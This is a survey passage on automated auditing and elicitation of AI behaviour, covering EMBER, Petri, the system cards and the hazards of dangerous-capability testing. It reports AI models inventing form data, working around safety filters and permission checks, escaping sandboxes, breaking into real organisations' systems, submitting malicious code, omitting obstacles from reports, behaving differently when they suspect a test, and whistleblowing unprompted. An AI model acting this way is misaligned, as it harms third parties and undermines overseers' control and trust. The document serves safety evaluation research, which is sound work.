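*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Jing Huang et al., 2025) compared fixed test conversations with ones that a probing model learned to write. Its method, EMBER, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play the user. Qwen3-4B sends many different messages to the target model, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of message more likely. One version writes a single message, and another writes two, with the target model's reply in between.

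Two of their tasks can be compared with existing benchmarks, whose conversations were written by people with help from language models. In the first task, the target model has answered a factual question correctly, and the user tries to make it take the answer back. The comparison uses 73 conversations from MT-Bench-101. In the second, the user has mentioned a preference, such as disliking the colour brown, and the test is whether the target model later ignores it. For this task, the team selected 20 conversations from MultiChallenge.

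The table shows how often each kind of test produced the failure. The EMBER figures are for the two-message version.

| Target model | Retracts a correct answer: fixed tests | EMBER | Ignores a preference: fixed tests | EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 36% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 52% | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 42% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 44% | 5% | 13% |
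| Qwen3 32B | 1% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| **Average** | **4%** | **39%** | **25%** | **19%** |

Within about a year of their release, the fixed tests could rarely get newer models to retract correct answers. EMBER got Llama 3.1 8B to do so about half the time, even though the model's scores of zero on the fixed tests would have made it seem to reliably stand by its correct answers.

On ignored preferences, the fixed tests found more failures than EMBER on average. EMBER did better on the two largest models, although 5% of 20 conversations is a single conversation. According to the paper's summary, fixed tests found few or no failures where EMBER succeeded 45%, 19% and 77% of the time on its three tasks. This is wrong for the 19%, which is the result for ignored preferences. The 45% is higher than the 39% in the table because it uses whichever version of EMBER did better on each target model.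 The 77% is for drawing out harmful text, which had no fixed benchmark for comparison.

EMBER also queried the target model far more often, a few thousand times according to the paper, while the fixed tests ran once. An untrained Qwen3-4B with similar instructions made the target models retract their answers only about 2% of the time, no better than the fixed tests, so EMBER's advantage came from practice against the target model and not from having a model write the messages. A person who could try thousands of messages might also improve a great deal.

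In the main experiment, EMBER was trained on the same 73 conversations later used to measure its success. This overlap is less of a concern than it could be, because training on one conversation still gave an average success rate of about 30% across the set when Mistral was the target model.

A high success rate can also come from one discovery repeated many times. Against Qwen3 8B, every message from the one-message version accused the target model of mixing things up and demanded that it admit its mistake. Against Llama, the message was that the answer was wrong and the model should acknowledge it. The fixed tests used at least three ways of expressing doubt. Huang and colleagues suggest training several probing models on different examples to get more variety.

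The scoring probably favoured EMBER too. During training, the small model earned more reward when the target model was more likely to write a phrase such as "I made a mistake", and the final scoring searched for such phrases. This trained EMBER to produce prompts that demanded an admission, while the fixed tests were mostly questions about whether the answer was right. Some of the failures are clear regardless of the scoring. When a user insisted that Canada was the largest country, Mistral apologised and agreed, then gave Canada's area as about 10 million square kilometres and Russia's as about 17 million.

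This experiment is good evidence that a fixed test can miss a failure that is easy to produce. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because people had named both behaviours in advance and EMBER found only new ways to cause them. The tests cut replies off at 128 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

### What long, real tasks revealed

Some failures appear only when an agent does a long task in a real setting. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for supplementing ordinary benchmarks with a few such tasks and having people closely read the records of the agent's work. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

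The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help once, when it lost track of where its login details were, and this was avoidable. Judged by the outcome alone, this was a clear success.

The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, although it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshots had obvious formatting errors.

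Reading the records also revealed an ability that nobody had set out to test. While the agent waited for Apple, it began handing the status checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes, although it had not been told to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. In an earlier project that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, where people manipulated it into giving away stock.

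The invented phone number would be hard to find with the single-reply tasks in Lu and colleagues' archives, because the agent had to reach a real form, lack a piece of information and have a reason not to ask for it. A probing model could simulate all this, but only if its scenario included the form. Once someone knows about the failure, a tool such as Bloom could generate hundreds of forms that ask for a detail the agent lacks and estimate how often the agent invents it.

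However, no automated method searched for failures in the same agent, so the case doesn't show that one would have missed the phone number. The failure may also have come to light more because the task was long and real than because people designed it, since a probing model could propose such tasks and read the records too. One run can't give a failure rate, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the records was incomplete. The task took about eight hours to set up and cost about $1,000, enough for two explorations like GPT-4o's. Nearly all of that money went to checking on Apple's review.

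### The missing comparison

None of these four studies had human explorers and a probing model test the same target model with the same budget. The survey of GPT-4o's tasks didn't either, because its participants rated tasks GPT-4o had written rather than looking for abilities themselves.

In Anthropic's auditing game, three of the four human teams found the model's hidden aim, while automated investigations found it only 42% of the time, even when an agent combined many of them. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team of researchers probably costs far more than one automated investigation. The game also had a single planted answer, so it can't show whether people or automated investigations would find a greater variety of unknown failures.

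### Estimating what nobody has found

Even a fair comparison between automated tests and tests designed by people would omit the failures that both missed. The rate of new discoveries can suggest that more remain, but not how many. For example, when GPT-4o explored itself, it was still adding a new family in roughly 20% of its late rounds.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

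Suppose two exploration runs on the same target model find 200 and 180 task families, with 60 in common. The first run found 60 of the second run's 180 families, or a third. If it found a third of all the families there are, the total is about 600. In general, if the runs find $n_1$ and $n_2$ families and share $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 180}{60} = 600$$

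Together, the runs found 200 + 180 − 60 = 320 different families, which leaves 280 of the estimated 600 unseen, or about 47%. The estimate has a standard error of about 50 families from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that finding a family in one run makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two similar probing models break this assumption because they tend to propose the same tasks. Suppose the target model has 1,000 families to find, but neither probing model would ever propose tasks from 400 of them. If each run samples the other 600 at random, the runs will still share about 60 families and the estimate will still be 600, even though 680 of the 1,000 families (68%) remain unseen.

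The size of the error depends on how strongly the two runs' discoveries go together. Let $N$ be the true number of families, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the shares that the two runs find, and $c$ the covariance, which is positive when the runs tend to find the same families. The expected overlap is then $N(p_1p_2 + c)$, so the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + c}$$

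In the example, $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.18 and $c$ is 0.024, which turns 1,000 into 600. More overlap makes the search look more complete:

| Families in common | Found by either run | Estimated total | Estimated share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 344 | 1,000 | 66% |
| 60 | 320 | 600 | 47% |
| 120 | 260 | 300 | 13% |

Two runs of the same probing model could easily produce the result in the bottom row. A developer might then report that the search was nearly finished, even though both runs had explored only the same small area.

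Other errors make the estimate too high. If the software counts two differently worded families as different when they test the same ability, it undercounts the overlap. False discoveries have a similar effect, because a task that is broken in one run is unlikely to appear in the other. If 10% of each run's families were false and none of these were among the 60 in common, the corrected estimate would be 180 × 162 / 60 = 486. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides abilities into families, so it is meaningful only for a fixed way of matching them.

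Using very different explorers reduces the problem of shared blind spots. Suppose human testers confirm 50 failures in a model, and a probing model's 200 confirmed failures in the same model include 10 of these. The probing model has found 20% of what the people found, and the estimated total is 50 × 200 / 10 = 1,000. Researchers can also look for what the 40 failures that the probing model missed have in common. The estimate may still be too low, because probing models learned from human writing and may overlook some of the same things that people do.

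## Use in testing models before release

Developers already use probing models to test new models before release, although nobody has run a fair comparison with human testers. Anthropic has included its auditing tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, helps with misuse or takes drastic action that nobody asked for. Developers test for dangerous capabilities separately and mostly by other methods.

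### How a Petri audit works

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph of ordinary English. In one seed from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the probing model has to play a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The patient should name a specific illness and say nothing clearly implausible.

The probing model, which Petri calls the auditor, writes the target model's instructions and the user's messages. If the target is meant to act as an agent, the auditor also creates the target's tools and makes up what they return, so a file the target opens may not exist.

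The auditor can also roll the conversation back. Suppose it plays a rail company's manager and asks the target, a booking agent, to hide refunds from customers. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier message and mention the refunds only in a long list of routine jobs. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch. Early versions of the auditor rarely rolled back and kept repeating the request, which usually led to more refusals, so Anthropic changed the auditor's instructions. Because of rollback, a worrying transcript may come from the most successful of several attempts.

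Finally, a judge model picks out the important passages, summarises the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details when it had to quote the passages first. A few dimensions are deliberately broad, including one for anything that needs attention, so Petri might record a fault that nobody listed in advance.

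Petri's main advantage is speed. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. Rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. But Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and much better at varying a person's idea.

### The first release

In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri with results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic called concerning.

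These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Adding 100 seeds that gave no opportunity for deception would lower every model's average deception score without making any model more honest. The comparisons also have weaknesses. GPT-5 judged three OpenAI models more leniently than the other judges did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as auditor, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B often failed to format their tool calls correctly, so a low score for either may reflect incompetence, such as being unable to send the email that would leak a document.

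Anthropic's main case study was whistleblowing, in which a target model reports its fictional employer's wrongdoing without being asked. Researchers gave the target a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, they identified four factors that might matter and varied them in controlled tests on several models:

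- **Independence.** Models working towards a goal of their own blew the whistle much more often than assistants that reported to a user, which usually just told the user.
- **Guilty leaders.** Models contacted outside authorities only when senior managers were clearly involved. Otherwise they preferred to raise the matter inside the company.
- **Dramatic hints.** A line saying that the regulator must not find out had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.
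- **Real wrongdoing.** Models blew the whistle less often when the company had done nothing wrong, but some still did. One company was dumping clean water into the sea, which its documents described as safe, while managers wanted to keep it quiet.

Anthropic already knew that models could blow the whistle, and had looked for this in earlier work with OpenAI. It learned more about when they do so from the clean water result, which suggests that models respond partly to how the story is structured and may be playing a part in what they take to be fiction. That makes the test a less reliable guide to what they would do in a real company. People also did much of the discovery by reading the transcripts, proposing the factors and designing the controlled tests.

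### Making the tests harder to recognise

Many small details revealed that conversations in the first version of Petri were artificial. The simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some messages contained dates from before the target's training had ended.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added a realism classifier, another prompted model that checks the auditor's planned actions and sends implausible ones back for revision. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to add background and varied names, remove wording that implied nobody was watching, and move opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. Some clues that the scenario is a test have to stay, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority.

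Anthropic tried the changes on ten target models. On the Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 20% of transcripts would do so in about 10.5% with both changes. The figures cover only suspicion that a model states. Anthropic had used such statements to revise the tests, and it expected unspoken suspicion to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much.

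The changes had a side effect. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, and when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had simply missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. The rate of misconduct in an audit is

$$P(\text{misconduct}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{notices})$$

If a model always notices the opportunity and takes it 10% of the time, the measured rate is 10%. If the more realistic version hides the opportunity and the model notices it in only 60% of transcripts, the measured rate falls to 6%, although the model's propensity hasn't changed. Auditors could avoid mistaking this drop for a change in propensity by also reporting how often the model noticed the opportunity.

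The full test in Petri 2.0 used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores per target. The margin of error is wider than it would be for 1,086 independent scores, because six scores come from each seed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and in its transcripts it repeatedly did something nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when questioned.

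### Real software and a new owner

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes evaluation tools. It wanted other developers and the public to see the results as neutral. The new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately, and it connects to Bloom for closer study of a single behaviour. As IT Brief New Zealand points out, Anthropic gave up direct control of a tool it uses on its own models. The transfer doesn't make Anthropic's own assessments independent, however. The contents list of a system card that Anthropic published that month has one entry for its in-house automated audit and another for external comparisons using Petri. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.)

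Dish, an add-on to Petri, places the target inside the software people actually use it with. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, this software supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them. This makes the tests more realistic but gives the auditor less freedom to create new situations. Dish suits coding agents such as Claude Code, while ordinary Petri is better for custom scenarios and broad comparisons.

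Realistic wording alone may not help much. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes training models to write like real users. The models' prompts were hard to tell from genuine ones, but this helped little. Other clues, such as the situation itself, may matter more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both uses and develops these tools. It used an early version of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before either was public, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists AISI's red team as a partner in the current version, which has over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. Its realism filter is off by default, probably because it adds cost, so two testers who both report "Petri results" may not have run equally realistic tests.

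### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's in-house audit is much larger than the public one. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, it runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 human-written scenarios and scores roughly 30 dimensions.

Anthropic uses the audit mainly to compare each model with earlier ones. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on this measure. In September, it released a model in two forms: Fable 5.1 for general use, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the audit. It was somewhat more likely to help with misuse and to believe users' unproven claims of authority, but less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

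The card's more surprising findings came from other sources:

| Source | What it found in Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started other agents with those checks turned off. |
| An outside tester | The model used a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, to read files outside it. |

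The incidents in the first row occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An audit can easily miss something so rare. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, and audit sessions are no more likely than others to provoke it, 2,300 sessions have only about a 21% chance of showing it at least once. Scenarios that put the model under pressure improve those odds only if somebody thought of the right kind of pressure.

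Events involving an earlier model, Mythos 5, were more serious. In June, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive action to achieve a user's goals. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation in July, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The June assessment had identified the general kind of fault, but not how severe it could be. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is the clearest case of unexpected behaviour changing a published judgement, though the automated audit did not find that behaviour.

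Outside the system cards, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

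Some later tests are similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's review of Anthropic's November system card, lists a test of whether the model will publish harmful material to public software registries. Anthropic probably added this test because of an earlier incident. Incidents can thus give auditors scenarios that neither people nor a probing model had proposed.

There is less evidence about other developers. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. The review doesn't link either finding to open-ended exploration. In late 2025, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report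 on Gemini 3 Pro named many tests without giving the results, but this is weak evidence about Google's practice a year later. None of these accounts describes a release decision that depended on something a probing model found without being directed to look for it.

### Dangerous-capability tests are still mostly built by hand

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a more direct effect on how developers release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. Anthropic therefore released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Because the model is skilled at hacking, Anthropic also set its filters to block more borderline requests for now. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra after the model reached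 the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity.

The tests behind release decisions start from a threat that people have already described. For Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists worked through biology scenarios with the model's help, and graders gave none of their reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In a cybersecurity benchmark, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Software can run and score a benchmark like this automatically, whereas in automated capability discovery a probing model also decides what to test.

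Petri is a poor substitute for testing capabilities on real systems because its auditor makes up the results of the target's actions. Anthropic acknowledges that the auditor may struggle to simulate complex software. A tester can use a simulated computer to see whether a model tries to break in, which is a propensity, but needs a real system to learn whether the attack would work.

Planned tests also require judgement. thezvi objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what biology result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the next threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

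### When the target suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 and its general-use version expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model doesn't express. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more out of 10:

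| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the suspicion influenced something the model did. cheema finds the wording confusing and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

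The possible error is easy to calculate. If a share $a$ of transcripts involve suspicion, $m$ is the overall rate of misconduct and $r_s$ is the rate in the suspicious transcripts, the rate in the others is

$$r_u = \frac{m - a\,r_s}{1-a}$$

Suppose the overall rate of misbehavior is 2% and a suspicious model never misbehaves. If $a$ is 43%, the rate without suspicion is only about 3.5%. If the detection method misses most of the suspicion and $a$ is actually 90%, the rate is 20%. The calculation assumes that the two sets of transcripts contain similar scenarios. That is doubtful because extreme scenarios raise more suspicion and also tempt the model more.

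thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic tested the effect of evaluation awareness more directly by suppressing the model's internal signals of it and rerunning the audits. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but later models are better at recognising tests.

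The same doubt applies to apparent improvements. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and better training may well explain it. But Mythos 5.2 is also the most likely of the three to suspect a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

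*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the target. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

### What field use can't show

Nobody can calculate how much an audit missed when it tests a model before release, because there is no complete list of the model's faults to check against, as there is for planted behaviours. Later incidents reveal some of the missed faults, but mostly those that cause visible harm or occur where somebody is monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-specific faults may be harder to find than it expects.

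Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic releases far more detail than most of its competitors, and it disclosed the sandbox incident with Mythos 5.1 even though it rated the severity as low. But it selected the examples in its October report and withheld some details to protect the organisations involved. Readers can't work out an audit's success rate from selected examples, because they don't know how many findings the developer left out or how many turned out to be false.

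Outside testers help. AISI, METR and a company called Frontier Design all examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Developers could also learn more from their own audits by recording, for every incident after release, whether the audit had tested for the behaviour involved and what score it gave. A few dozen such records would show whether audits fail mostly because nobody wrote the right scenario, because the target behaved better under test, or because the judge overlooked what happened.

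## Hazards of generating dangerous-capability tests automatically

Specialists still write most tests of dangerous capabilities by hand. A discovery loop could write them much faster, but the probing model may refuse to write them, and the tests it does write may themselves be dangerous.

### When the probing model refuses

Developers train their released models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A probing model with this training may refuse to write a task about a dangerous ability, because the request can look much like one for help causing harm. The target model may refuse to attempt the task, and the judge model may refuse to grade the answer. In Bloom, Gupta and colleagues pass the tool's written account of the behaviour from stage to stage, partly so that its own models don't refuse to continue.

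Refusals can easily go unnoticed in the results. Automated Capability Discovery stores a task family only if the probing model finishes it, so a refusal leaves no entry in the archive. Someone reading the archive can't tell whether the target lacks an ability or the probing model declined to test for it. In an earlier example, an unsuccessful run lowered a tester's estimated probability that the target had some ability from 50% to 42%. If the probing model refused to write nine out of ten suitable tasks, the same result would lower it only to 49%. Testers should therefore record refusals separately, whichever model makes them.

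Developers can also remove the refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company sometimes runs tests with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety training. It also describes a milder option, which keeps the safety training but omits the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public release. Anthropic does this to measure what the underlying model can do, and says this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

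In that account, the models without safeguards are the ones being tested. Anthropic doesn't say there whether helpful-only models also write or grade the tests. Using one as the probing model would be riskier in one respect, because the probing model generates each new question instead of only responding to the questions it gets. Anthropic evidently sees access to such models as a risk, since it added Petri scenarios in which the target can use a helpful-only model.

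### Tasks and answers that are harmful in themselves

The answer key to a dangerous-capability test and the target model's successful responses may each contain exactly the information a would-be attacker lacks. Publishing them could therefore be unsafe, unlike publishing the answers to a test about train times.

Lu and colleagues published all their code and logs, including tasks with the answers written into them. This was reasonable for recipes and word puzzles, but the output of a search for dangerous abilities would need tighter control. A Capability Report would too, because it collects the most surprising successes in one place. Lu and colleagues point out that a run might reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, which the developer could then block before release. Until then, the archive contains a working attack that may also work on other companies' models.

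### A precedent from drug discovery

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, faced a similar problem in 2021, after Spiez Laboratory invited it to speak about how drug-discovery software could be misused. Spiez is a Swiss government institute that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company had a program that invented molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted medical effects and penalizing predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity.

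*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the program took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic.

Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team neither narrowed down the list nor made any of the substances, and that they wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line. Their 2022 paper left out details of the method, although the peer reviewers could see them. Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. The work led to a White House briefing, talks to government and scientific groups, and a phone call with the FBI.

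Critics questioned what the result meant in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve what seemed possible in theory, and that new regulation could be premature. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, call the study a wake-up call, but note that chemists already know how to make older chemical weapons, which would be easier than developing new ones. Their co-author Cédric Invernizzi had also co-written the original paper. Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, quotes Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech on the expertise and materials needed to make a new compound and handle it safely. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating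 candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

Nobody tested the predicted toxicities either. A search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules also keeps ones whose toxicity the scoring program overestimated, so some of the 40,000 are probably false discoveries. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not how toxic its products are. The ease of redirection matters more for capability discovery, because someone planning misuse could run the same search for dangerous abilities that a safety team runs.

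### Novelty leads away from what people have reviewed

The drug company knew what it was asking for, so it could plan how to protect the results. Free exploration gives less warning because the loop selects for new tasks, and the next one is likely to differ from anything a reviewer has approved. Success on a hazardous task can also lead the loop to generate a related one.

A list of forbidden subjects covers only the dangers its writers anticipated. For example, a loop might move from puzzle ciphers to rules for choosing passwords, and then to the security of a real login page. Each step is small, and a filter that checks only for repeats would not stop it. A run of 5,000 generations can include many such steps before anyone reads the archive. In Petri, people can review the opening instructions before a run, although the conversations may still take an unexpected turn.

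### Containing code and agents

Lu and colleagues ran all generated code in containers, isolated software environments that blocked unauthorised network access and restricted access to the host computer's files. They also told the system not to use the internet or the file system, and checked its code with static analysis, which inspects a program without running it. They found no attempts to use either.

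These safeguards suit short programs that set a question and mark a text answer. Such a program is complete before it runs and rarely needs files or a network. They would not be enough for agents that use tools:

- **Static analysis** needs a finished program. An agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can inspect the whole sequence in advance.
- **Blocking the network and files** prevents many of the tests. The agent that published a breathing-exercise app could not have done so from inside a sealed container.
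- **A container** can have flaws, and an agent skilled enough to need a hacking test may find them. In July 2026, as Anthropic recounts, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **An instruction to stay offline** works only if the agent follows it, which may be one of the things the test is meant to find out.

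An agent needs controls that operate while it works. A separate system, which the agent can't change, could allow only approved connections, record all traffic and stop the run if something unexpected happens. Simulated versions of outside services would let the agent send messages or upload files without affecting anyone, but would make the test less realistic.

Isolation can also fail because of a simple mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been asked to find secret information on a fictional network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed the problem until July.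 A random check of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. All three had safety training, so testers can't rely on that training to make up for failed isolation. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions, but it had turned them off for the tests.

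### Published tasks as training data

Gupta and colleagues warn that hand-built tests can lose their validity if they end up in a model's training data. Bloom reduces this problem because it can write new scenarios from the same seed file. The main harm of training on an ordinary test is inflated scores, but a model trained on a test of a dangerous ability may also learn that ability from the published answers.

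Removing the answers from an archive of dangerous tasks doesn't fully remove the hazard, because someone could still use the tasks to train a more dangerous model if the scoring code works. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could improve themselves by practising on the tasks that a discovery run produces. Task families with automatic scoring are well suited to this because a training program can reward correct answers without showing the model a solution.

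### What each safeguard costs and misses

Developers have several ways to reduce these hazards, and each can leave something undiscovered:

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it may leave undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Experts must design them and check that they predict the real ability | Abilities that depend on specifically dangerous knowledge |
| Human approval before exploring a sensitive area | Specialists' time, and delays to the search | Dangers in areas that nobody marked as sensitive |
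| Restricted access to the generating model | Vetting users, securing the model and keeping logs | Abilities that outside testers would have thought to look for |
| Withheld answer keys | A trusted organisation must mark the answers | Errors in the keys |

A stand-in task tests a similar skill on safe material. For example, a tester could ask a model to plan a long laboratory procedure with harmless substances, or to find a flaw in a program written for the test. An ordinary model is less likely to refuse to write or grade such tasks, so stand-ins often avoid the need for a helpful-only model. But a model may do well on the stand-in without having the specialist knowledge the dangerous task requires, or may have that knowledge and fail the stand-in for an unrelated reason. The tester also doesn't learn whether the model would refuse the real request.

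Ekins recommends keeping a person in the loop and weighing the risks and benefits before starting. Weighing them beforehand matters because a computer can produce dangerous knowledge without any laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that biological models can increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments.

Having specialists review flagged proposals can cost more than the search itself. Suppose a filter flags 2% of 5,000 proposals and a specialist spends 15 minutes on each flagged one. The review would take 25 hours and cost $1,250 at $50 an hour, compared with about $450 for GPT-4o's whole exploration of itself. Approving an area once is cheaper than approving every task, but the loop may then generate tasks the reviewer did not intend to approve.

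Urbina and colleagues proposed restricting access to drug-discovery programs. Scientific American describes waiting lists that would let a provider check users' credentials, and an online interface that could limit how many molecules each user generates. A developer could restrict access to a helpful-only probing model in the same way. But if it approves only one probing model and a small team, it loses much of the variety that other models and testers would bring.

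Withholding the answer keys lets outsiders see the questions without seeing dangerous answers. But some generated answer keys are wrong, and outsiders can't find errors in keys they never see. A trusted organisation could run a marking service that returns only a pass or a fail, although it would have to limit attempts so that nobody could find the answer by trial and error. Withholding the keys also does little if the question gives away the dangerous idea, or if a capable model can work out the answer.

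It makes sense to begin with stand-ins for dangerous tasks and seek approval for the real ones only if the results suggest that the model may have the ability. A random sample of areas should also go to specialists even if the stand-ins show no sign of the ability, because otherwise a poor stand-in could hide a danger indefinitely.

### The risk of not looking

Developers could avoid these hazards by keeping dangerous subjects out of the search, but people who want to misuse the model would still explore those subjects. Urbina and colleagues had never thought about how someone might misuse their software until the invitation arrived. Brackmann and colleagues find that researchers' lack of awareness is often a bigger problem than their intentions, and argue that risks are easier to reduce if people consider them early.

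Searching for dangerous capabilities can also create danger. Ekins later asked whether his team should have published its work, and he advises others to ask whether such work should be done at all.

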